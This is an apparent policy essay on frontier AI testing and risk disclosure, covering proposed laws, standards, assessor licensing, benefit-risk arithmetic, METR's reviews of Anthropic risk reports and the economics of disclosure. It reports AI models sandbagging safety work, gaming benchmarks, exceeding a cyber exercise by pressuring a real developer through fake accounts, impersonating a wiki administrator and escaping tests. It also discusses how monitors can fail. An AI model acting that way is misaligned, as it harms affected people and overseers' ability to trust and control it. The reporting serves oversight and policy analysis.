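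For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published a reporting standard called STREAM in August 2025. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and the human baseline performed, and how they interpreted the results. A reader can then see whether Alder's novices had studied biology. STREAM covers the quality of the report, not the test, so a company could do well by fully describing a weak test. This focus on reporting makes STREAM a good model for a disclosure duty, and lawmakers could adopt it without first agreeing on which tests are best.

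### The developer's own framework

Alder could write its own standard in weeks, and its staff know the model better than anyone else does. In its work on GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI retired tests that had stopped being useful, built new ones, and surveyed outside experts about its thresholds, all without needing anyone's permission.

Testing standards that developers set for themselves are not independent. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. There are arguments for both changes, but OpenAI was deciding how strictly to judge its own products.

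Company frameworks are still a useful starting point. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviews a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. She recommends that Congress base its disclosure rules on the frameworks and reports that companies already publish and on the templates in SB 53 and the EU code, instead of inventing a new format.

### Agency rules and the 180-day deadline

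Under the July FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and create a licensing system for assessors. An agency is more independent than a developer, and its rules bind companies that would never adopt such standards voluntarily.

The deadline looks unrealistic. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary's position. The bill gives the office no budget and no special power to hire experts, and it never mentions CAISI. The Under Secretary would also have to follow normal federal rulemaking, which generally means publishing a draft and considering public comments. If the public had 60 days to comment, as it did on AI 800-2, about four months would remain to hire staff, write the rules and deal with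 objections.

An existing institute took longer to write voluntary guidance, which is easier than setting mandatory standards. CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, published its first draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January 2025. The second consultation closed in March 2025, but in December the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still showed no final version. Khan gives a worse example from cybersecurity, where four years after Congress passed a law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure, the government had not settled which incidents companies must report.

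If the department misses the deadline, the largest developers could face less outside scrutiny than the states would have imposed. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, their duty to hire an assessor starts only after the department has licensed one, but the ban on new state rules about auditing and transparency doesn't depend on a licence. Khan sees the same danger in OpenAI's proposal, which would also override state laws before the federal tests exist.

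Expertise is expensive too. *Frequently Asked Questions*, which Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office wrote for the June draft, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year; the draft would have authorised $100 million. OpenAI proposes that CAISI address the shortage by developing its methods with the companies. Khan objects that this lets the companies help design the methods used to evaluate them, and argues that the government could instead acquire the access and staff to do the work itself.

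The FRONTIER text requires the Under Secretary to review the framework rules every year, but changing them would normally require another round of comments. Khan thinks the extra round causes delay but is also a safeguard, because open consultation makes it harder for companies to shape the rules in private.

### How the EU negotiated its code

The European Commission's AI Office began work on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere. Thirteen independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote the code. They published drafts in November, December and March, missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and finished on 10 July. The Commission and the member states endorsed the code on 1 August, a day before the duties took effect.

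The code took just over nine months to write, which is fast for such a detailed document. The Act helped by letting the Commission impose its own rules if the code was not ready or not good enough, so companies could not gain merely by stalling.

The changes between drafts show who had influence and what they cared about. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. By the third, discrimination had moved to a list of additional risks for them to consider. Civil society groups opposed this change and complained that the developers had separate workshops with the chairs. The chairs had good reason to consult the developers closely, since the developers knew the most about how the tests work, but the developers also had the most to gain from softer rules.

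The code is strong on expertise, and more independent than a company's own framework, because people outside the industry wrote it. Revising it could require another large negotiation. The drafters reduced the need for revisions by requiring "state of the art" methods instead of naming tests, but this leaves the AI Office to argue with each company about which methods qualify.

### Formal standards bodies

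Standards organisations write technical rules for everything from plugs to medical devices, usually through committees that work by consensus. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC develop AI standards through their committee JTC 21. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the two organisations for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025, they approved special measures to speed up the work, including letting some standards skip a separate final vote. The Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason when it proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

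These standards concern AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, so they would not set out how Alder should test Alder-4. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models can use the code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised European standard exists. Given JTC 21's record, that may take years.

In December 2023, the international bodies ISO and IEC published a standard that a frontier developer can use, ISO/IEC 42001. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews a company needs to handle AI risks in an orderly way. An outside auditor can certify that Alder has such a system, but the certificate would not show whether Alder's limit of five steps is sensible, or whether anyone tried hard enough to exceed it.

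An ISO standard typically takes about three years from proposal to publication. A committee on that timetable would risk standardising a test that every new model passes. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, beat a hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had expected to last much longer. Setting standards by consensus also favours organisations that can afford to send staff to meetings for years, which again means large companies. This method suits the parts of testing that change slowly, such as vocabulary, record-keeping and the qualifications of auditors.

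### Assessors who propose their own methods

The FRONTIER Act's other route is to let private organisations compete as assessors. Each applicant would send the Under Secretary a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. Expert panels could advise the Under Secretary, who could grant a licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate to ensure acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete.

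Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system of "regulatory markets" in April 2023, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. King supports the FRONTIER version because assessors could replace an outdated test without waiting for Congress, and the market might attract engineers who would never take a government job. Trahan's office made the same argument for the June draft, calling private assessors "inherently more agile than a federal regulator".

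That is an advantage over the other routes, but the government would still need expertise. An official who can't design a good test of a model's ability to help with pathogens will struggle to judge whether someone else's test is adequate. The department would also need to notice when a method went out of date, because an assessor whose licence depended on that method would be unlikely to report it.

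Competition may not reward rigour either. King expects developers to avoid assessors known for being slow or incompetent, but developers may also avoid those known for being strict. Since each developer would choose its own assessor, an honest firm with demanding methods could lose business to a competent but more lenient one. The rules on assessors' finances could limit this, as could a high minimum standard for every assessment, which the bill requires the Under Secretary to set.

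Khan questions whether a private market is worth building. She suggests that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to assess, the government might do the job faster and more independently itself.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

All the assessors would work towards the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under the June draft, CAISI would have decided what was acceptable together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. The July text puts the benefit-risk test in the statute but gives no numbers.

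Every decision to release a model trades benefits against risks, and a law that requires companies to weigh them openly is better than one written as if the risk could be zero. A model that speeds up the search for medicines may save lives, so delaying its release can also do harm.

The difficulty is the arithmetic. Suppose, as before, that Alder expects $20 billion in benefits from Alder-4 and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Dividing the benefit by the cost gives a break-even probability of 0.2%, or 1 in 500. The model is acceptable only if the probability of a catastrophe is below that figure.

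An assessor has to build the probability from parts because nobody can observe it. She might multiply the number of serious attempts at a biological attack while Alder-4 is in use by the extra chance of success it gives each attempt, and by the chance that a successful attempt becomes a $10 trillion catastrophe. Suppose each of her best guesses could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

| Estimate | Serious attempts | Extra chance of success | Chance that success becomes a catastrophe | Overall probability | Expected loss |
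|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3 | 0.33% | 0.83% | 0.0037% | $0.37 billion |
| Middle | 4 | 1% | 2.5% | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| High | 12 | 3% | 7.5% | 2.7% | $270 billion |

The benefits are 54 times the expected loss on the low estimates, but the loss is more than 13 times the benefits on the high estimates. Errors of a factor of three are modest for guesses like these, yet together they change the ratio of benefits to expected loss by a factor of more than 700.

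Better tests of the model would be of limited help, because an uplift study would inform only one of the three factors, the extra chance of success. Even if a perfect study confirmed the 1% figure, the expected loss could still be anywhere from $1.1 billion to $90 billion, so Alder wouldn't know whether it was above or below the $20 billion line. The other two factors depend on criminals, public health and luck, and Alder's staff have no special knowledge of these.

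The verdict also depends on how the assessor handles her doubt. If she uses only her middle estimate, the model passes. If she instead averages all three rows, giving the middle row a 90% chance of being right and the other two 5% each, the expected loss is about $22.5 billion and the model fails, because one unlikely row contributes more than half the total. Averaging is the standard approach in decision theory, but the bill doesn't require it, so two careful assessors with identical beliefs could reach opposite conclusions.

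The definition has other gaps. It allows more danger as a model becomes more popular. If Alder's expected benefits doubled to $40 billion, the tolerable chance of catastrophe would double to 1 in 250. It also applies to each model separately, although ten models that each carried an independent risk of 1 in 500 would together create a risk of about 2%. And if the benefits already outweighed the risk, Alder could decline to install a $1 million filter that would halve the danger. British workplace law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a similar clause would require Alder to install the filter.

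The Under Secretary could use the minimum requirements for assessments to make the standard more workable. The department could publish its own figures for the number of likely attackers and the damage they might do, since intelligence agencies and epidemiologists know more about both than any AI assessor. It could also require every assessor to average over the same range of estimates. The figures would still be rough, but assessors would then disagree only about the model, which they can test.

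### Fixed tests or required outcomes

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see the lack of named tests as a strength. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard and letting assessors compete over methods. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". King adds that the model itself may stop being the right thing to regulate, because so much can depend on how other companies customise and use it.

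Fixed tests are much easier to enforce than outcome standards. If the law required Alder to run an official test and report the score, a court could quickly establish whether it had done so. Under an outcome standard, the court would have to decide whether Alder's safeguards "adequately" reduce catastrophic risk, and each side could hire experts to argue its case. A disaster might be the clearest proof that an assessor had judged the safeguards wrongly.

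But a company can train for a fixed test. After a year of training on the official ten steps, Alder's next model might refuse all of them and still help with ten similar ones. Keeping the questions secret reduces the problem. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data they can't have been trained on, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme starts with models that interpret images, not with dangerous abilities. However, outside scientists can't point out flaws in a test they aren't allowed to read. China's standard sets only the pass marks and leaves the questions to the companies.

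ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, from August, that takes the opposite approach by giving organisations a method for building their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This makes sense for a hospital choosing software, because its needs differ from a bank's, but it is less helpful to a regulator who wants to know which of two frontier models is more dangerous.

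A law can combine both approaches by making the outcome standard the duty and a small set of official tests the minimum evidence for meeting it. A company that passed the tests but ignored other signs of danger would have no immunity. Each test could expire after a year unless the government renewed it, so a saturated test would lapse even if nobody had time to repeal it. This arrangement would fit King's proposal that CAISI develop shared methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. The methods would also be useful in an emergency. Under the July text, the Commerce Secretary must apply any relevant methods he has published before finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which would give a court something firmer to review than his opinion.

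## Do companies disclose the risks they know about?

The largest American developers now usually publish a safety report with a new model, which they did not always do in 2025. It is less clear that readers can rely on these reports. METR, an independent evaluator, has compared several of Anthropic's risk claims with private evidence. It accepted the company's main conclusions but found weaknesses in the arguments for them, and some of the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version.

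### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and did not publish a model card until 20 August.

No American law required these reports at the time, although Google and OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish one with each significant new model. Under SB 53, calling a release experimental would probably not excuse a developer, because the duty begins when outsiders can use the model for anything beyond testing it. xAI's report would have been six weeks late. OpenAI would have had a better defence for GPT-4.1, since the law requires a report only for new or substantially modified frontier models. But outsiders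 could not easily have checked it, because OpenAI had not published the model's training compute.

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the releases that outsiders have studied most closely, including GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, have all come with system cards. Those models come from only two companies, so they are weak evidence of how well the rest of the industry complies. The debate about these two companies is now over whether they did what they promised and whether their reports are complete.

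### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model the company had rated High for cybersecurity. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the release broke SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's safety framework called for extra safeguards on models with High cyber ability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have used those safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was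 "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card.

OpenAI published its clarification of the wording along with the model that depended on it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the original wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the question before release. The group also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts.

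OpenAI explained its interpretation publicly, which gave critics something specific to dispute. But a duty to follow a framework is much weaker if the developer can decide what an unclear sentence means when it has to comply. The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### What the scorecards measure

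Several groups score companies on how much they publish. In the best-known scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan, Klyman and colleagues give a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the method. The researchers changed the list of indicators and scored several secretive companies for the first time, so the two averages cover different companies and different indicators. Many of the indicators also concern training data, computing power and how customers use a model, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Companies also earn points for disclosing a result, whether or not it is accurate. Alder, the imaginary developer, would earn the same credit for disclosing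 a score of six whether it got that score with careless prompts or after three months of serious effort.

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to slow the development of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies based on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies received a D or D-. No company received a grade above D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans.

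Experts can notice when a long document contains nothing of substance, which a points system may not detect. But their grades are harder to reproduce, because another panel might be more generous. The overall grade also covers governance, present-day harms and other matters, so a reader can't infer from a C+ how candid a company is. A company that discloses little may get a low grade because it is careless or because the panel had no evidence to judge it by.

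The same ambiguity affects an academic audit of the 2023 White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public conduct and found an average of 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have poor security, while others may have good security but reasonably withhold details that could help thieves.

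Safety frameworks are easier to audit because they are supposed to be public commitments, so an omission is a real defect. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, said what capability would make them pause development, or described a systematic way to look for risks nobody had thought of.

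That result matters more now that SB 53 makes companies follow their frameworks, since a company can't break a limit it never set. But none of these audits can reveal a danger that a company knows about and leaves out, because that requires comparing what the company says publicly with what it says privately.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

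Anthropic's argument on misalignment has eight main claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without being noticed. Another is that they are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, how it trained these, and tests of their behaviour. It also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

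Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. METR has sometimes been given more information. For its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five redacted passages and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

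Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept all its conclusions.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the company's alignment training or safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

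This agreement is much less reassuring than it first appears. If the risk is low because the models are not yet able to cause a catastrophe, it will rise as they improve, and Anthropic will then have to rely on the parts of its argument that persuaded METR least. The company acknowledges some of this uncertainty in its report, which lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that their capabilities or behaviour might change suddenly as models get larger.

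Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A "low" rating is weak evidence of safety if the method often misses high risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If a method rated 90% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones "low", a "low" rating would reduce her estimate to about 3%. If the method instead gave that rating to 60% of dangerous models, her estimate would fall only to about 14%.

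The public report was also incomplete in a way that favoured Anthropic. The reviewers saw examples that the company had left out of the report, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But even a careful reader of the public report would probably have overestimated the safeguards.

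### A survey of 16 people and a factor of two

If AI systems take over research, progress could become too fast for people to manage. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's finding about the model's abilities relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

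The survey covered only sixteen people, so even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all of them had answered that the model could not do the work, up to about 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed. The company had also summarised one missing answer as a negative one. METR (2026) criticised the survey's framing and coarse questions as well, and pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it.

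If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It eventually agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including the results of its own evaluations. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review, so the review probably led to some corrections, but readers in February had only the original version.

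The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

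The public statement may well be true, but 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. Anthropic reported that it thought the figure was below two but left out how close it was, which made a near tie sound like a clear result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

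These criticisms don't show that Anthropic is less honest than its rivals. METR could find the miscounted answer because Anthropic allowed an outside review. A developer that refuses one will have no such errors on its public record, however many it makes.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might operate outside their control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions.

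### When outsiders found the problem first

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models might have reached the internet. It found three break-ins and disclosed them on 30 July. The company had done this search quickly with an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts. It noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

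Preparing for METR's visit was enough to expose the error. Anthropic also had to choose between speed and completeness, because a full account would have taken several more weeks to publish. Publishing early and correcting the record was probably the better choice, though a company could also use haste to excuse a search that it never meant to be thorough.

Britain's AISI discovered another problem itself, during a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the model's cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)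 describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

Anthropic and AISI each found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be better training, or the newer models' greater ability to detect that they were being tested. If Anthropic had been the only source, the public might not have known that there was a second explanation.

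In OpenAI's case, one of the outsiders was Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. It announced on 16 July that an attacker had broken into its systems, using more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. KQED reported that OpenAI identified its own models as the source days later. The delay may reflect only the time it took to trace the attack.

In a separate incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. On 26 May they began making some edits under the name of one of the site's administrators, with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. The public learned of this only in September. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months. If he is right, the company kept quiet about a warning sign during a summer in which several developers' models were breaking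 out of tests.

### Misleading without a false sentence

Suppose Alder runs four biology tests on Alder-4. The model does badly on three, but on the fourth, the planning exercise, it helps novices complete six steps. Alder publishes only the first three results and writes, truthfully, that the model "showed limited biological capability on these tests". Or Alder could publish the fourth result without mentioning that its testers had only an afternoon and that better prompts might have raised the score to eight. SB 53 bans misleading statements as well as false ones, but an official would need to know about the unpublished test to bring a case.

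The name of a respected evaluator can create a similar impression. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and Anthropic included a summary in the system card. METR had access for 10 business days, half the time the EU code treats as suitable for most tests, and ran five tasks (METR, 2026). It set out to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not check whether the company had complied with its own thresholds or whether the model was aligned. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026).

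METR wrote both summaries without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit them before METR approved the final text. METR discloses this, but a hospital executive who skims a long system card may remember only that independent experts evaluated the model.

Vague thresholds make a report almost impossible to contradict. If Alder writes that its model gives novices no "significant" help and never defines the word, neither six steps nor eight would prove it wrong. OpenAI had much the same advantage over the Midas Project, since nobody could settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy without an agreed measure of it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing and verification is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. They do report scores on alignment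 benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

Cotra is right that an auditor can't verify a claim with no clear meaning. But even if nobody yet knows how to measure the danger itself, auditors can check whether a test took place, which version of the model it used and whether the summary matches the data. METR did useful work of this kind when it found the miscounted survey answer.

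A company can also change a threshold before a model reaches it. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its previous risk report and the one in August. An update may make a threshold stricter, looser or just clearer, so readers who see "not reached" in two successive reports need to check that both use the same threshold.

Calvin has a broader complaint about how Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. He says that the third version, from 2026, dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also says that Anthropic was the first developer to write a second, weaker document, a "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out both charges, and the reply from Anthropic's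 chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as its support for SB 53 and its strict biological safeguards. The argument for flexibility has some merit, because a company that wrote its framework before it understood the tests will have made some bad rules, and keeping them doesn't make anyone safer. But promises that a company can revise whenever they become expensive don't commit it to very much.

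If a developer puts cautious language in the framework it publishes under SB 53 and more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, those promises may be much harder to enforce. Members of the public who read the voluntary policy could wrongly assume that the state can hold the company to it.

### What companies volunteer

AI developers sometimes disclose information that embarrasses them. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic ran its models for contractors without the filters that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. The public learned of the lapse, which affected 133 million chats, from Anthropic's August risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also revealed in the report that it had a model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release.

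Anthropic also described mistakes in training. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through several and credits the company for admitting things it did not have to. During one production run, Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. It had often exposed models' chains of thought to grading, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good but is less useful as evidence. Agents with access to sensitive resources had also once run without monitoring or restrictions.

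OpenAI has made similar admissions, though they do not help it sell its product. It reported that it would probably not reliably catch GPT-6 Astra deliberately failing tests, and later that the model had secretly done worse work on some safety research.

Companies have sometimes invited criticism before anyone required it. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger from the company's own models as practice for future obligations. Anthropic released it in October 2025 with a review by its own staff and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The company shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its review.

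Voluntary disclosure still lets the company choose when to disclose. Anthropic described the missing filters in August 2026, about four months after the lapse had ended, and anyone who had assessed its biological safeguards during the previous year had lacked a relevant fact. Outsiders also cannot use the problems a company discloses to estimate how many it has withheld, because a company that releases a few bad results to look candid could publish a report very similar to a candid company's.

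### Good reasons to redact

Companies are right to withhold some details. A full account of a successful jailbreak would show readers how to repeat it, and a description of the gaps in a company's monitoring would help a spy. It might even help a later model trained on the report.

Withholding commercial secrets is harder to judge, because in AI, secrecy can also serve safety. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Both an Anthropic shareholder and someone worried about an AI race have reason to want that information kept private, so an outsider can't tell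 which motive decided a particular cut.

The terms of the assessment limited the damage from Anthropic's redactions. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, say that material had been redacted, and say whether a finding depended on it. It listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who fully trusted its judgement should not treat its conclusions as certain.

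Readers learn more from a redacted report if they know whether the withheld evidence supports or weakens its conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote that the withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, which corrected an impression left by the public report without revealing any technique that an attacker could use. A disclosure law could require a similar note for every redaction that affects a conclusion. The developer could write the note, but someone who had seen the full text would have to confirm it.

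## Can a duty to disclose known risks discourage companies from looking for them?

A duty to disclose known risks can discourage companies from looking for them if the law lets companies choose not to look. Economists have shown how such a rule can make testing unprofitable. In the best-documented failures in the chemical, drug and car industries, however, companies ran tests whose bad results never reached the public, or built products that performed well only during the test.

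### Why silence can count as bad news

One economic argument suggests that disclosure laws are often unnecessary. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) describes a seller with a box that can hold 100 apples. The seller may not lie, but he may be vague. If he says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, she concludes that the box is empty. Every seller with something in the box therefore does better by revealing how much. Economists call this unraveling, and Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result in *Good News and Bad News*.

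If unraveling worked for AI, Alder would publish its score of six on the planning exercise, because outsiders would otherwise assume that Alder-4 had completed all ten steps. A law against lying would then be enough, without a duty to disclose.

The argument assumes that the seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it at little cost. It also assumes that buyers know the seller has this information, care about it, and expect the worst if the seller doesn't disclose it. Frontier models don't fit these assumptions well. Outsiders often can't tell which tests a developer ran, and they can't easily check a score, because it depends on how hard the testers tried.

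Even in a laboratory experiment that meets Grossman's conditions, people don't behave quite as he predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had volunteers play a game in pairs. One player saw a number from one to five and either revealed it or stayed silent, and the other guessed it. The first player earned more for higher guesses, and the second for more accurate ones. The first players revealed high numbers and hid low ones. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The players who hid numbers had predicted this fairly accurately, so they had good reason to stay silent.

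Customers do get that kind of feedback about how well a model writes code, since they use it every day, but nobody gets repeated feedback about catastrophes. The game was much simpler than a real market, but it's hard to see why people would be more suspicious of an omission from a long system card than of a missing number in the game.

### How compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

A duty to disclose can discourage testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". In their model, sellers can test for free. Without a disclosure law, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested his product and is hiding the result, so he may as well test and publish. With the law, a silent seller who obeys it can't have tested. Buyers then have no reason to think his product is worse than average,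 so he can safely skip testing.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies what happens when testing costs some companies more than others. A simplified example shows the main effect.

Suppose Alder's model, Alder-4, has a 50% chance of having a flaw that leaks customers' files. Alder would earn $100 million from the model if customers knew it didn't have the flaw, $20 million if they knew it did, and $60 million if they knew only that the chances were even. A test that shows whether the model has the flaw costs $5 million. One in three developers in this market cannot run the test.

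If disclosure is voluntary, the other four developers test their models. On average, two find that their models are sound and publish the result, while two find the flaw and say nothing. Customers see four silent developers, two untested and two hiding a flaw, and can't tell them apart. A silent developer therefore earns $40 million, halfway between $60 million and $20 million. If Alder tests, it has an even chance of earning $100 million or $40 million, which averages $70 million, or $65 million after the cost of the test. Alder therefore tests, because it would earn only $40 million if it didn't.

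Now suppose the law requires every developer to publish any result it has, and all of them comply. Customers can then infer that a silent developer hasn't tested its model, so that developer earns $60 million. If Alder tests, it has an even chance of earning $100 million or $20 million, which also averages $60 million but leaves only $55 million after the cost of testing. So neither Alder nor any other developer tests, and customers learn nothing about any of the six models.

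| Rule | Alder's average earnings if it tests | Earnings if it does not test | What Alder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | $65 million | $40 million | Tests |
| Compulsory disclosure only | $55 million | $60 million | Does not test |
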